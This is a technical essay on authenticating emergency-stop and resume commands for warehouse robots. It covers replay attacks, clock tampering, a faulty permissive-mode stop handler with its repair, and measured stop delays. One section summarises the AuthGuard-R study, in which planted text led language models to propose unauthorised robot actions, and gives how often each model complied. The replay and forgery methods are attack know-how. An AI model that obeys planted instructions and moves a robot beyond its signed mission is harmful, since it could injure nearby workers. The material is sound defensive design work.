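By default, RCAN's *Replay Attack Prevention* has robots reject ordinary messages more than 30 seconds old. The operator can set this limit anywhere from 5 to 300 seconds, but for safety messages it may not exceed 10. Robots therefore reject any stop message more than 10 seconds old. The stated reason is to avoid confusion from severely delayed delivery.

If a stop message sits in a buffer while people check the floor and release the fleet, its arrival would halt robots that are free to move. That would delay work by minutes, but rejecting a stop that nobody has yet acted on could kill someone. *Network Timestamps*, from the American research organisation MITRE, warns more generally that rejecting old messages causes trouble when a network misses its delivery guarantees or an attacker finds a way to slow it down.

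Clock error makes this worse, because RCAN allows each clock to be up to five seconds off. If the supervisor's clock is five seconds slow and robot 17's is five seconds fast, a new stop message already appears ten seconds old to the robot. Another second in transit puts it outside the window, even though both clocks meet the specification. The safety page requires robots to accept a stop whatever the state of their clocks, but RCAN's *Constrained Transport Encoding* requires a robot to reject the shortest type of stop message if the robot has no clock to check it against.

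Numbering the stops removes the conflict. Suppose the supervisor's console numbers its fleet-wide stops and sends number 8. If robot 17 has never seen number 8, it halts, even if the message took a minute to arrive. If it has already received the reset for number 8, it logs the late message and carries on. The robot therefore doesn't need a clock to tell whether a late stop is still in force. Once someone has reset a stop, a saboteur also gains nothing by replaying a recording of it, which answers part of the objection about halting the fleet.

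### Delivering a stop twice does no harm

Messaging systems usually offer three levels of delivery. The sender can transmit a message once without checking that it arrived (at most once), repeat it until the receiver acknowledges it (at least once), or use a longer exchange that also prevents duplicates (exactly once). RCAN's *Quality of Service* requires exactly-once delivery for an emergency stop but only at-least-once delivery for a resume.

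This looks backwards, since a duplicate stop changes nothing. *Delivery guarantees*, a guide from the connected-device platform ThingsBoard, recommends at-least-once delivery for receivers that can handle repeats safely. It also explains the danger of exactly-once delivery in MQTT, the messaging protocol that VDA 5050 uses. Exactly-once delivery takes four packets, and the receiver doesn't process the message until the third arrives. On a weak connection, a robot could keep driving with the stop message already in its memory.

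RCAN avoids that problem by having the robot halt on receipt, before it acknowledges anything. But the longer exchange then adds little, since at-least-once delivery would also tell the supervisor that the stop had arrived. The longer exchange also creates a contradiction, because the delivery rules have the robot acknowledge a duplicate stop without processing it, while RCAN's replay rules have it process the duplicate and log a warning. Processing the duplicate is safer, because the robot may have been released after the first copy arrived.

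A duplicate resume can matter, so the protocol requires every resume to have a fresh timestamp and an ID that the robot has not seen before. The robot looks up the ID before it verifies the signature, because verification takes more computing time and an attacker could otherwise overload the robot with junk messages. It should store the ID only after the signature has passed, because forged messages could otherwise fill the ID memory, which holds 10,000 entries by default.

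A sender that gets no acknowledgement within half a second tries again, up to three times by default, with pauses that grow from 100 to 400 milliseconds. If every attempt times out, it gives up after 2.7 seconds. RCAN then requires the sender to halt itself. That makes sense when one robot is warning another about a shared task, but halting a fleet server does not stop a robot that never received the message. At one metre per second, robot 17 would have travelled 2.7 metres by then and would still be moving. OpenCastor describes its own version as retrying until acknowledged, and there is no good reason to give up on a stop sooner. A watchdog on the robot has to stop it if no attempt gets through.

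RCAN requires a fleet-wide stop to reach up to 100 robots within 500 milliseconds on a local network. The server broadcasts the stop, or sends each robot a separate message in parallel if a broadcast can't meet that limit. But the broadcast is a fleet command, and only messages of the protocol's safety type get the priority that skips every queue. A broadcast stop therefore has lower priority than a stop sent to a single robot, unless a developer makes an exception.

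### A stop in 32 bytes

An ordinary signed RCAN message takes 400 to 800 bytes, which is too long for LoRa, a slow, long-range radio system that carries at most 255 bytes at a time. The protocol therefore defines a 32-byte frame that can hold only an emergency stop or an acknowledgement. The frame has two bytes for the type, eight each for the sender and receiver, four for the time, eight for a shortened signature and two for a checksum. Because the frame cannot carry a resume command, a message protected only by the weaker, shortened signature cannot restart a robot.

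The shortened signature doesn't work as described. The frame carries the first 8 bytes of a 64-byte Ed25519 signature, and the robot is supposed to compute the signature itself and compare those bytes. But computing it requires the sender's private key, and the robot has only the public key, which can check a complete signature but not a fragment. A message authentication code would work, because the sender and robot share a secret key and can both compute the code. If the code is cut to 8 bytes, a forger has about one chance in 18 billion billion per attempt.

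OpenCastor has since removed Ed25519. According to its changelog, version 2.2 permits only ML-DSA-65, a signature scheme designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. An ML-DSA-65 signature is about 3,300 bytes long and fills thirteen LoRa frames, so the 32-byte stop message needs a new design.

Address clashes are a smaller problem. The frame compresses each robot's name to four two-byte codes, for its registry, organisation, model and individual unit. Robots of one model in one warehouse differ only in the last code, which has 65,536 possible values. Forty such robots form 780 pairs, so the chance that two share an address is about 1.2 per cent. RCAN gives the risk for a thousand robots as 1 in 4 billion, but a thousand of the same model would produce seven or eight clashes on average. Stopping two robots instead of one does little harm. It is more serious if an acknowledgement from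 robot 23 appears to come from robot 17, because the supervisor would believe that robot 17 had stopped. The registry should check for clashes when it enrols each robot.

Radio transmission time also limits stop messages. At LoRa's slowest setting, one frame takes about 1.2 seconds to send, and European rules for the band allow 36 seconds of transmission an hour. Sending separate stop frames to 40 robots would take 48 seconds, more than the hourly allowance. At the fastest setting, they would take 2.4 seconds.

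### An old resume after a new stop

Replaying recorded commands is an old way to attack machines. Trend Micro's *A Security Analysis of Radio Remote Controllers for Industrial Applications* (2019) examined seven manufacturers' handheld radio controls for cranes and other heavy equipment. It showed that an attacker could record a transmission and resend it to move the machine, or repeat a recorded emergency stop to keep the machine from working. Some manufacturers have since issued new firmware. Fleet commands now also travel over ordinary computer networks, so an attacker may not need to be within radio range. The EU's Machinery Regulation, unlike the Directive it replaces, will require control systems to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard.

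A replayed message could start robot 17 as follows. The worker has already stopped and reset the robot once because of a fallen box, and the server is about to tell it to resume.

| Time | Event | Latest stop | Robot 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:40 | Server sends a signed resume for stop 41, and an eavesdropper records it | 41 | Moving |
| 10:00:43 | Worker sees the kneeling colleague and presses the button | 42 | Held |
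| 10:00:47 | Worker resets the button, expecting the robot to wait for a resume | 42 | Ready |
| 10:00:49 | The eavesdropper sends the recorded resume again | 42 | Depends on the checks |

The copy has a valid signature because the eavesdropper has not changed it. It is nine seconds old, so it also falls within the ten-second window. A robot that checked only the signature and the timestamp would start moving with two people beside it.

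RCAN's check for repeated IDs catches this copy, but it would miss a message that the robot had never received. Suppose the first resume message for stop 41 is delayed at a congested access point, and the supervisor, seeing no movement, sends another with a new ID. The robot obeys the second message, then stops again when the worker presses the stop button. After the reset, the first message arrives. It is recent, correctly signed and new to the robot, so the robot would accept it even though no attacker was involved.

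An attacker can also replay an old resume message by changing a robot's clock. RCAN lets robots set their clocks by ordinary network time, which is unsigned by default, although it also permits a protected version. If someone sets robot 17's clock back by an hour, an hour-old resume message looks recent, and the robot no longer stores the message ID it would need to recognize the repeat.

| Message that arrives after stop 42 | Time window only | Window and message ID | Signed stop number |
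|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the resume for stop 41, nine seconds old | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Delayed resume for stop 41 that the robot never received | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| Hour-old copy, after someone set the clock back | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| New resume for stop 42 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

The robot compares the number in a stop message with its own count, so the check doesn't depend on a clock. The signature has to cover the number, or an eavesdropper could change 41 to 42 in a recorded message and pass it off as new.

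The count must never go backwards. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), a proposal for authorising the actions of robots controlled by language models, makes this an explicit condition of its proof against replay. If the robot can restore its memory to an earlier state after a crash, an old command can become valid again without anyone breaking the signature. Robot 17 should therefore write each new stop number to permanent storage, and mark a resume as used so that a second copy can't end a later pause.

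### What a resume message has to contain

Robot 17 can start the exchange by reporting that it is ready once someone has reset the last open stop. Its report includes the number of its latest stop and a random value it chose when it last started up. The server copies both into the resume message, and the robot accepts the message only if both match its own. A resume prepared before the robot's last restart therefore fails even if the stop numbers have repeated.

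| Field | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Identity of the robot | A resume for robot 16 starts robot 17 |
| Number of the latest stop | An old resume ends a new stop |
| Start-up value from the robot | An old resume works again after the robot loses its memory |
| Message ID | The robot can't tell a retry from a second command |
| Time limit | A resume starts the robot long after anyone checked the aisle |
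| Sender and key | The robot can't refuse a sender who may stop it but not start it |
| Reference to a person's approval | An agent can send a resume that nobody approved |
| Signature over all of these | Anyone on the network can change the other fields |

The robot can enforce the time limit without synchronised clocks by starting a timer when it reports that it is ready and rejecting any resume that arrives more than, say, two minutes later. The server then has to request a new report and a new approval.

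RCAN's standard envelope already has the target, message ID, time, sender and key. It also has a field for the ID of the message being answered, which could link a resume to a stop sent over the network. Pressing the physical stop button produces no message, so the resume would have to carry the stop number in the command-specific part of its message. Approval is sent separately, in RCAN's human authorisation messages.

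If the fleet server signs every resume that the agent requests, a valid signature proves that the server sent the message, but not that a person approved it. The stop number does not prove approval either, because a program can copy the latest number into a resume without anyone having looked at the aisle. The key that signs resumes after an emergency stop should belong to the program that records the human decision, and the agent should have no way to use it.

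### VDA 5050 and safety fieldbuses

The current version of VDA 5050 has no signed stop or resume message. Its emergency-stop field only reports a stop and can't cause or clear one. The nearest equivalents to stop and resume commands are startPause and stopPause. The server sends these as instant actions, which a robot handles as soon as it receives them instead of waiting until it reaches a point on its route. Both use the same message type, so resuming a robot is as easy as pausing it.

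Each message has a timestamp and a running number that counts messages, not stops. Security depends mostly on how the warehouse configures the broker, the program that passes messages between the server and the robots. A well-configured broker encrypts its connections, requires every device to log in and lets only the fleet server issue commands to robot 17. These controls establish that a message came through the broker from an approved device, but not whether a supervisor or an agent asked for it. A stopPause must therefore never end an emergency stop on the robot, however well the warehouse protects the broker.

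Factories have long sent stop signals over networks with safety fieldbuses, and PROFIsafe is a common one. The two safety devices run all the checks themselves, so PROFIsafe does not depend on the network between them being reliable. Each message carries a running number to detect lost or repeated messages, a code for the pair of devices to detect misrouting, and a checksum to detect corruption. The receiver uses a timer to detect delay. If any check fails, the receiver goes to its safe state.

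These checks detect accidental errors, but a checksum involves no secret, so an attacker who can alter messages and knows the settings can also compute a matching checksum. A signature shows who wrote a message, but it can't help the robot detect when one is missing, and it comes with no figure for dangerous failures per hour. A safety-rated network stop that also resists attack needs both kinds of protection, for instance a safety protocol running inside an authenticated connection.

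Fieldbuses also show a way to avoid authenticating stops. Like the 24-volt circuit behind the stop button, such a bus usually lets a machine run only while valid messages keep arriving. No separate stop message exists to be forged or lost, so the designer can apply all the cryptography to the messages that permit movement. The drawback is that every radio dropout stops a robot.

### A gate between the agent and the robot

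The threats discussed so far come from outsiders who forge or replay messages. An agent misled by something it has read poses a different problem, because its commands still come through the proper channel with the proper credentials. A robot could also drive safely to a place where nobody sent it.

In AuthGuard-R, published by Chepuri and Srivastava in September 2026, a person first signs a mission that lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and areas, numerical limits and an expiry time. A language model may then propose any action. A program with fixed rules compares each proposal with the signed mission, and a second program separately checks whether the action is physically safe. The robot acts only if the proposal passes both checks. Text that the model reads on a sign or in a document can influence its proposals but can't alter the mission.

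A first test, without any language model, used eleven actions that were physically safe but unauthorised, including a replayed command and a mission meant for another robot. A safety check alone let all eleven through. The two gates together blocked them all and still accepted seven legitimate actions.

Two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, then received missions along with planted text meant to change those missions. In half the trials, the planted text's wording came from fixed templates, and in the other half, another model revised it after each response.

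| Model | Followed the fixed text | Followed the revised text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50 of 60 | 36 of 60 |

The models proposed an unauthorised action in 109 of 240 trials, and the gate rejected all 109. The models differed widely in how often they did this, which is a good reason to keep authority out of the model, since replacing one model with another could multiply the number of bad proposals. The gate's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gate applies fixed rules and the trials repeated six kinds of attack ten times each, so they amount to far fewer than 109 independent tests.

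During the experiments, the gate once let a robot return to its base when it should not have, because the signed mission left out the condition that the battery had to be low. After the researchers added the condition, the gate rejected the same action. A warehouse could make the same mistake by signing a mission that permits "resume" without requiring that no stop causes remain. Chepuri and Srivastava did not report any tests of resetting or resuming after an emergency stop. They call their results preliminary and have not yet connected the gate to a simulator or to ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software.

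The gate rejects an action if its signature is invalid, a field is missing, the robot's state is out of date or the checking program throws an error. A few emergency actions are approved in advance, including stopping, releasing a dangerous force, asking a person for help and returning to a marked safe position. Returning to a safe position needs an exception when the robot's emergency stop is latched, because the agent could otherwise use it to make the robot move without a resume command.

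The gate can also crash. Chepuri and Srivastava warn against letting the robot's controller execute the model's output directly when this happens, and they make the gate a mandatory part of the path to the motors. The stop command needs a separate path around the gate, because otherwise a crash that blocks every resume would also block the stop.

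## How an early return in permissive mode skips the stop handler

The gate between an agent and a robot can run normally, report that it has accepted a stop, and do nothing. This is more misleading than a crash, after which the gate gives no answer.

Suppose robot 17's software handles every incoming message in one function. The set `open_stops` holds the stop causes that nobody has reset, and `running` is true while the robot is allowed to carry out move orders.

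```
 1  function handle(message):
 2      if mode == PERMISSIVE: return "allowed"
 3      if not permitted(message): return "denied"
 4      if message.type == STOP:
 5          open_stops.add(message.cause)
 6          running = false; halt_motors()
 7      if message.type == RESET: open_stops.remove(message.cause)
 8      if message.type == APPROVAL: return ask_person(message)
 9      if message.type == RESUME and not valid_resume(message): return "denied"
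10      if message.type == MOVE and not running: return "denied"
11      return "allowed"
```

The function carries out stops and resets itself. A separate motion program carries out moves and resumes when the function returns "allowed", and a resume also sets `running` to true. In permissive mode, the function returns at line 2, before the later lines run.

An engineer switches robot 17 to permissive mode on Friday to try a new route and forgets to switch it back. On Monday the supervisor sees on camera that the robot is heading for the kneeling colleague, and sends a stop from the console.

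| Message | Reply | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | "allowed" | The set stays empty and the robot keeps driving |
| Reset | "allowed" | Nothing changes, and any stop recorded before Friday stays in the set |
| Resume | "allowed" | The motion program starts the robot without any check of open stops, stop number or approval |
| Approval request | "allowed" | Nobody sees the request, and the agent's program may take the reply for a person's consent |

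If the console displays the first reply as "stop accepted", the supervisor has no reason to send the stop again or to radio the colleague.

The button on the robot still works, because it acts through the safety PLC. But once the worker has released the button and pressed Restart, the robot can accept an old or unapproved resume, because line 9, the only check that would block it, never runs.

### Why the code looks reasonable

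The function both decides whether a sender may give a command and carries out safety messages. Returning early is good style for a permission check, and "allowed" is the right answer in permissive mode. A function like this probably starts as a permission check, and someone adds the stop handling later because every message already passes through it. Line 3 has a milder form of the same fault, since it refuses a stop from a sender whose key has expired, even in normal mode.

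Ordinary tests miss the defect because they check permissive mode and the stop handler separately. One group of tests confirms that permissive mode returns "allowed" for every message type, including a stop. Another confirms that a stop halts the motors in normal mode. Both groups pass, and together they can reach 100 per cent line and branch coverage, even though no test sends a stop in permissive mode and checks whether the motors halt. In *Proposal*, a forum thread about safety checks placed just before a robot's motors, one respondent asked for a test suite that covers ways to bypass a check as well as its expected use.

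The notes for one OpenCastor release on 14 March 2026 reported 11 adversarial tests "proving all 5 invariants hold". In that release, the drivers, which are the programs that operate particular motors, used the safety layer only if they opted in. The tests may have been sound, but they couldn't establish anything about a driver that bypassed the layer. The next release, also dated 14 March, moved 18 drivers to a function that routes their commands through the layer automatically.

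### Defects of the same kind in real software

The pseudocode is an invented example. OpenCastor's release notes don't mention a stop lost to an early return. *Closing 17 RCAN v2.2 compliance gaps in one sprint* (Merry, 2026), in which OpenCastor's author describes an audit against the RCAN specification, doesn't mention one either. The 17 gaps were mostly missing features, such as message fields and a command for managing delegated authority. An audit like this checks that the specified parts exist, so a function with a misplaced return could pass it.

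The security fixes that OpenCastor released on 20 March come closer. The release notes name them without explaining them:

- The "RCAN-Signature bypass" let a message avoid the signature check.
- The "None-principal scope skip" seems to have let a message with no identified sender avoid the check on what its sender may do. A principal is an identified sender, and `None` is Python's value for something missing.
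- The "WebSocket JWT bypass" concerned the login token for connections that stay open.

If the second name means what it appears to, that fault has the same structure as line 2, except that a missing value, rather than a mode, selects the lenient branch. These faults would let the wrong sender issue commands, which matters most when the command is a resume.

An early return caused a vulnerability in OpenClaw, a gateway for AI agents. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-30522* (2026) traces it to a function that approved any request from the same computer before checking the request's credentials. This allowed unauthorised access, and the maintainers fixed the flaw in March 2026.

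A stop can also fail after the software has accepted it. *fix(gateway): recover from hung agents* (teknium1, 2026) repairs such a failure in a chat agent. Before the fix, the `/stop` command set a flag for the agent to read, but a hung agent never read it, so the user kept seeing "writing..." with no output. The fix catches `/stop` earlier and unlocks the session. That would not be enough on a robot, because unlocking a session doesn't halt whatever the hung program has already set in motion.

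The most similar robot case is unresolved. In *RegulatedPurePursuitController detected a collision ahead but robot doesn't stop*, a user of the ROS navigation software reported that the robot detected an obstacle, raised an error and drove on. The user suspected that the software never sent a speed of zero. A respondent doubted this because the program above the controller sends a speed of zero after a short tolerance period, regardless of which controller fails.

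Some industrial equipment has a mode that deliberately allows commands to bypass a safety function. Safe Torque Off prevents a drive from producing the power that turns its motor. Rockwell Automation's *Safe Torque Off bypassed* warns that a technician's direct motion command may bypass this function while the safety controller is in Program Mode. Rockwell displays the warning on screen, whereas line 2 gives no warning.

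### What agent frameworks let a mode switch off

Frameworks for software agents have permission modes because people tire of approving every file edit. The frameworks differ in which checks they still run in the most permissive mode.

AgentScope has five modes, and the operator's rules for denying a tool call or requiring a question to the user apply in all of them. A tool can also examine its inputs and raise a safety question, for instance when a command would delete a whole disk. AgentScope explains that if the tool marks the question `bypass_immune`, a general "allow" rule can't suppress it. Bypass mode skips the question despite this marker, on the reasoning that a user who chose that mode has opted out of safety prompts. So if the agent's "resume robot" tool raises a question about open stops, bypass mode skips it, but the user is still asked if the operator has written an explicit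 rule to ask before every resume.

According to *Permission modes* in its manual, Bernstein, a program that runs coding agents, gives each rule a severity. In bypass mode, it enforces only critical rules and treats every other matching rule as permission, even a "deny" rule. If an operator labels "no resume while a stop is open" as high instead of critical, bypass mode therefore allows the resume. Bernstein applies the first rule that matches, so a broad "allow" placed above a critical rule also overrides it. The manual is inconsistent about calls that match no rule. According to one passage, they are allowed outside the default mode, but according to another, a person is asked. Bernstein fixes the mode for the whole run, though, and falls back to the strictest mode if the configuration contains one it doesn't recognise.

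GoClaw's *Panic Stop* checks each incoming message for the word STOP before any other processing, which is the order a robot needs, then cancels all of that user's running sessions. But a setting can turn *Panic Stop* off, and it works only for chat messages. An automatic stop call from another program, such as the controller of a button on the warehouse wall, doesn't trigger it. GoClaw also can't recall a network request it has already sent, so a move order on its way to robot 17 would still arrive.

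### A confidence threshold on the emergency stop

Several RCAN settings can block a stop or let a resume through, although there is no single permissive switch. RCAN's *Physical AI Safety. At the protocol layer* includes one of these settings in its example configuration. The robot's model outputs a confidence score for each proposed action, and the protocol rejects any action that scores below a threshold. The example sets the threshold at 0.85 for navigation, 0.90 for manipulation and 0.50 for ESTOP, with a comment that emergency actions are "always considered". With these settings, the protocol would reject a stop for robot 17 that had a confidence score of 0.40.

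The threshold should be set by weighing delay against harm, as in the rule for doubtful stops. A threshold of 0.5 treats losing a few minutes as equally bad as crushing a colleague. If harm is 10,000 times worse than delay, as in the earlier illustration, the threshold should be about 0.0001, and even that assumes the model's stated confidence is a reliable probability. Having no threshold on stops is simpler, and the configuration recommended on RCAN's safety page has none.

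Under version 1.2 of the RCAN specification, a command that is subject to a gate but has no confidence value fails that gate. A person's stop command has no confidence value, so software that put human stops through the ESTOP gate would block all of them unless the operator had set the gate to let failures pass.

That setting, "allow", is available for every confidence gate, and human-approval gates have an equivalent for timeouts. With that equivalent set, if nobody answers within the time limit (30 seconds in the specification's example), the robot proceeds and logs that it bypassed the gate. If the gate controls a resume after an emergency stop, the robot resumes without anyone having approved it.

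The processing order in RCAN's *§6 Safety Invariants* can also block a stop. It lists eight steps, from checking the sender's token to passing the command to the motors, and the last happens only if all the others succeed. The list has no exception for stops, although another rule on the same page puts safety messages ahead of all others. A robot programmed to follow the list literally will drop a stop whose token has expired. Step seven writes the audit log, so a full disk would also prevent the stop from reaching the motors. The list is sound for a resume, since a robot that can't record why it started should stay where it is.

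OpenCastor's descriptions of its software don't quite agree. *The Universal Runtime for Embodied AI* advertises that an emergency stop is "never blocked". *robot-md-gateway* describes a newer component that the project calls the only path from an agent to any motor, but as of May 2026 it still lists stop precedence as planned work. *Safety & Protocol 66* states that no configuration can disable the safety layer, yet an operator can set the consent threshold for physical actions to "none", and RCAN's safety page says developers can switch off the watchdog. A claim that safety "cannot be disabled" should come with a list of the checks it covers.

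### The repair

The function should look at what a message is before it looks at the mode.

```
 1  function handle(message):
 2      if message.type == STOP:
 3          running = false
 4          open_stops.add(message.cause)
 5          halted = halt_motors()
 6          return "stopped" if halted else "stop failed"
 7      if message.type == RESET: return try_reset(message)
 8      if message.type == RESUME: return try_resume(message)
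 9      if message.type == APPROVAL: return ask_person(message)
10      if not running: return "denied"
11      if permitted(message): return "allowed"
12      if mode == PERMISSIVE and signed(message): log(message); return "allowed"
13      return "denied"
```

Lines 2 to 6 handle stops first, in every mode and for every sender. Lines 3 and 4 only change values in memory, so they are quick and unlikely to fail. Slower steps, such as writing the log or saving the stop number to disk, must wait until the motors have the command to halt. The function should also report what happened instead of whether it gave permission. For example, when Beam Bots, a framework for robot software, disarms a robot, it sets the robot's state to "error" instead of "disarmed" if any step fails, raises an error or takes longer than five seconds. An emergency stop needs a shorter time limit, because robot 17 could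 travel five metres in five seconds.

The function now checks the mode on a single line, which it reaches only for ordinary commands to a robot that is already free to move. Permissive mode lets a known sender issue commands outside its role, and the function logs each case. The function still rejects unsigned commands.

**A resume fails closed.** `try_resume` starts the robot only if it can confirm that the set is empty, the stop number is current, the signature is valid and a person has approved. It refuses if a field is missing or if an error or timeout occurs. Mecademic, which makes small robot arms, applies a similar rule to industrial networks that repeatedly send the same block of bits. According to Mecademic's *Version 10.1.0*, clearing the "pause" bit is no longer enough to restart the arm, and the controller must also set a "resume" bit. This prevents a controller that restarts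 with all its bits at zero from starting the arm by accident.

`try_resume` must also be the only way to start the robot. In the faulty version, the motion program acted on any resume marked "allowed" without checking anything itself. Web services have the same problem when requests arrive by several routes. Agno's *Enforce scopes the same way on every path* (2026) describes how an agent framework was changed to run the same access check for people's logins, service accounts and tool connections.

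Even the repaired function can't run if its computer has frozen, so one stop path stays outside this program. On robot 17, the button and the safety PLC provide that path. *Protective Stop* (2026), a listing by the Open Source Hardware Association (OSHWA), describes a cheaper device, a remote with a physical switch that sends an encrypted heartbeat ten times a second. An onboard program stops the machine when the heartbeat carries a STOP message or ceases. That program must run separately from `handle`, or one fault could disable both.

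Changing the mode in software should itself stop the robot, as turning the mode key does on the MiR250. The agent should have no tool for changing the mode.

### Testing every combination

Because the defect lies in a combination of conditions, the test has to cover every combination of mode, message type and sender. A small system has two modes, five message types and three kinds of sender: one entitled to send the message, one with a valid signature but without that right, and one the robot can't verify. The test table therefore has 30 cells. It assumes a closed network, where the robot obeys even an unverified stop.

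| Message | Mode | Entitled | Known, not entitled | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Normal | Halt and latch | Halt and latch | Halt and latch |
| Stop | Permissive | Halt and latch | Halt and latch | Halt and latch |
| Reset | Normal | Remove the named cause | Refuse | Refuse |
| Reset | Permissive | Remove the named cause | Refuse | Refuse |
| Resume | Normal | Start if every condition holds | Refuse | Refuse |
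| Resume | Permissive | Start if every condition holds | Refuse | Refuse |
| Approval request | Normal | Ask a person | Refuse | Refuse |
| Approval request | Permissive | Ask a person | Refuse | Refuse |
| Move order | Normal | Carry out if running | Refuse | Refuse |
| Move order | Permissive | Carry out if running | Carry out if running, and log | Refuse |

The modes differ only when a known sender issues a move order it isn't authorized to give. If a reviewer finds any other difference, either the code or the table is wrong.

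Each of the 30 cells needs a test from each of the robot's three states (held, ready and moving), which makes 90 tests. Each test checks the reply, the set of open stops, the log and the command that reached the motors. The faulty function fails in 17 cells: all 15 in permissive mode and the two in normal mode where line 3 rejects a stop. Bernstein's developers test their own table this way, with 62 tests that cover every combination of mode and severity.

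Such a table doesn't cover sequences, such as a stop in normal mode, then a switch to permissive mode, then a resume. A model checker can, because it works through every state that a simplified model of the program can reach. The property to verify is

pending ≠ ∅ ⇒ motion = off

where *pending* is the set of stops that have reached the robot and that nobody entitled has reset. The model has to keep this set itself. If the property referred to `open_stops` instead, the supervisor's lost stop would not violate it, because the faulty function never adds that stop to the set. A second property is that motion changes from off to on only through a valid resume, so that neither a reset nor a change of mode can start the robot.

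With two possible stop causes, the model has at most 64 states (two modes, four possible contents for each of the two sets, and motion on or off) before the designer adds stop numbers and approvals. The checker would find a violation in the faulty function in one step, when a stop arrives while the robot is moving in permissive mode and motion stays on. The proof for the repaired function covers only the model, which assumes that `halt_motors` halts the motors.

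### Developers still need a permissive mode

A developer with a new robot may have no signing keys and half-finished roles, so strict checks would block nearly every command. Without a permissive mode, developers will delete the checks, and a deleted check logs nothing and may never be restored. This is a good reason to relax the rules on who may move a robot, but not to ignore stops, because hardly any experiment requires that. If a faulty sensor keeps stopping the robot, the developer can disconnect that sensor and leave the rest of the stop path working.

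For many purposes, a developer can avoid the risk altogether by using a mode that sends nothing to the robot's controller. *Should robot software have execution authorization separate from deployment?* describes RLSOK, a program that decides whether a robot may run a given software release. In its "shadow mode", RLSOK makes all its decisions but sends nothing to the controller. This is easy to confuse with the "observe" mode in *Detecting execution collapse before hard E-stop*, in which the robot drives normally while a program compares its movements with its orders and doesn't intervene. A developer who wants to try a new agent safely needs a shadow mode. An observe mode is useful for adjusting a new check before anyone relies on it, as long as the older protections stay on.

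### What reading the code can establish

An analysis tool can find this defect without running the program. The developer writes a rule that every path a stop message can take must reach `halt_motors` before the function returns, and the tool reports that the path through line 2 breaks the rule. This finding is enough to justify the repair, which takes about a dozen lines. The tool examines only the code it is given, so it would miss a driver that accepts commands by another route.

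How often the defect injures someone can't be determined from the 11 lines of code, because it depends on how often people send remote stops, how much of the time robots are in permissive mode, and how often the button, the scanner or luck prevents an injury anyway. To use invented figures, suppose the warehouse sends 200 remote stops a year to robots that are in permissive mode 1 per cent of the time. Two stops a year then have no effect, and if one lost stop in 1,000 injures someone, the warehouse can expect an injury every 500 years. If the robots are in permissive mode 5 per cent of the time and one lost stop in 50 injures someone, it can expect an injury every five years.

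A fleet could measure the first two quantities if each robot recorded its mode with every stop it received. The faulty function returns before it writes anything, so the robot's own log would have no record of the lost stops.

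## Measurements of remote stops, and robots that are unsafe when stopped

A stop message that reaches a working safety handler still takes time to act, and robot 17 keeps rolling in the meantime.

### How far a robot travels after a call to stop

Suppose robot 17 is moving at speed v when a danger appears. It continues at full speed while someone or something detects the danger (time t₁) and while the stop command crosses the network (time t₂). If the command never arrives, t₂ is the timeout of the watchdog that stops the robot instead. The robot then brakes with a steady deceleration a. Braking takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/2a, so the total distance is

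d = v × (t₁ + t₂) + v²/2a

Doubling the speed doubles the first part and quadruples the second. The table assumes instant detection and a deceleration of 1 m/s², an invented figure for a robot whose load could slide.

| Link delay or timeout | Distance before braking at 1 m/s | Total at 1 m/s | Total at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 milliseconds | 0.01 m | 0.51 m | 2.02 m |
| 300 milliseconds | 0.3 m | 0.8 m | 2.6 m |
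| 1 second | 1 m | 1.5 m | 4 m |
| 10 seconds | 10 m | 10.5 m | 22 m |

RCAN's watchdog on the AI program has a default timeout of ten seconds. A robot whose AI has crashed could therefore cover ten metres before braking, unless its scanner or another local sensor stops it first. A much shorter timeout would be impractical, because a language model can take several seconds to produce its next command. The designer can instead limit the distance by making every order end by itself. If the AI can only tell robot 17 to drive two metres and halt, the robot travels two metres at most, however long the timeout is.

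### Five thousand switchings of a wireless stop

In *Athena*, Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) measured the link delay for a remote stop they built from about €83 in parts. Athena is a 50-kilogram tracked rescue robot from the Technical University of Darmstadt. Its operator carries a handset with a stop button that locks when pressed and releases with a twist. The handset transmits its state 20 times a second over Bluetooth and over a second short-range radio link, and about nine times a second over LoRa. Athena's motors get power only while the receiver keeps a signal line high. If nothing arrives on any link for 300 milliseconds, the receiver lets the line drop, cutting motor power.

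The researchers switched the stop a thousand times in each of five settings.

| Setting | Average delay and spread | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Clear view, 12 m | 8 ± 3 ms | 29 ms |
| Behind a pillar, 3 m | 8 ± 5 ms | 113 ms |
| Through a closed glass door, 12 m | 8 ± 4 ms | 62 ms |
| Through a stone wall, 12 m | 33 ± 29 ms | 128 ms |
| Clear view, 12 m, LoRa only | 249 ± 4 ms | 268 ms |

These figures are for the return of power after a release, not for the stop itself. Stops would have been harder to time precisely because the voltage drains slowly through the measuring circuit when the power goes off. The 300-millisecond cut-off could also have stopped the robot before a late message did. Release times are a reasonable substitute for stop times over the radio link, since both messages take equally long to send. They leave out anything that happens only during a stop, including the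 braking distance. At its top speed of 1.5 m/s, Athena would travel 0.4 metres during the longest delay, before braking starts.

Fabian and colleagues point out that even the worst delay only about doubles a person's reaction time. In practice the supervisor is probably slower than that, because they have to notice the kneeling colleague on a screen, decide, and reach for the button. If that takes two seconds, robot 17 travels two metres at 1 m/s, several times the distance any of these links would add.

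### Driving on after the signal is gone

*Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Bremers and colleagues, 2024) describes a stop command that did not arrive, a case that a delay table does not cover. In the summers of 2022 and 2023, the researchers drove two robotic rubbish bins around New York plazas by remote control. The motors idled unless the operator held down a button, so letting go was supposed to stop the robot at once. During early testing, a robot went out of range just before the stop command reached it, and its motor controller kept executing the last command it had received.

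Software on the operator's side could not fix this because it had lost contact with the robot. The researchers put a watchdog on the motor controller board that shut the motors down after one second without a signal, so the operator's program had to keep transmitting even when the robot was standing still.

The watchdog detects when commands stop arriving, but it can't detect a program that is stuck repeating "forward at 1 m/s". Each timer therefore needs a signal from the program whose failure it is meant to detect. On robot 17, a heartbeat from the radio module would show only that the radio works, not that the fleet server is still running.

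### Stops that nobody asked for

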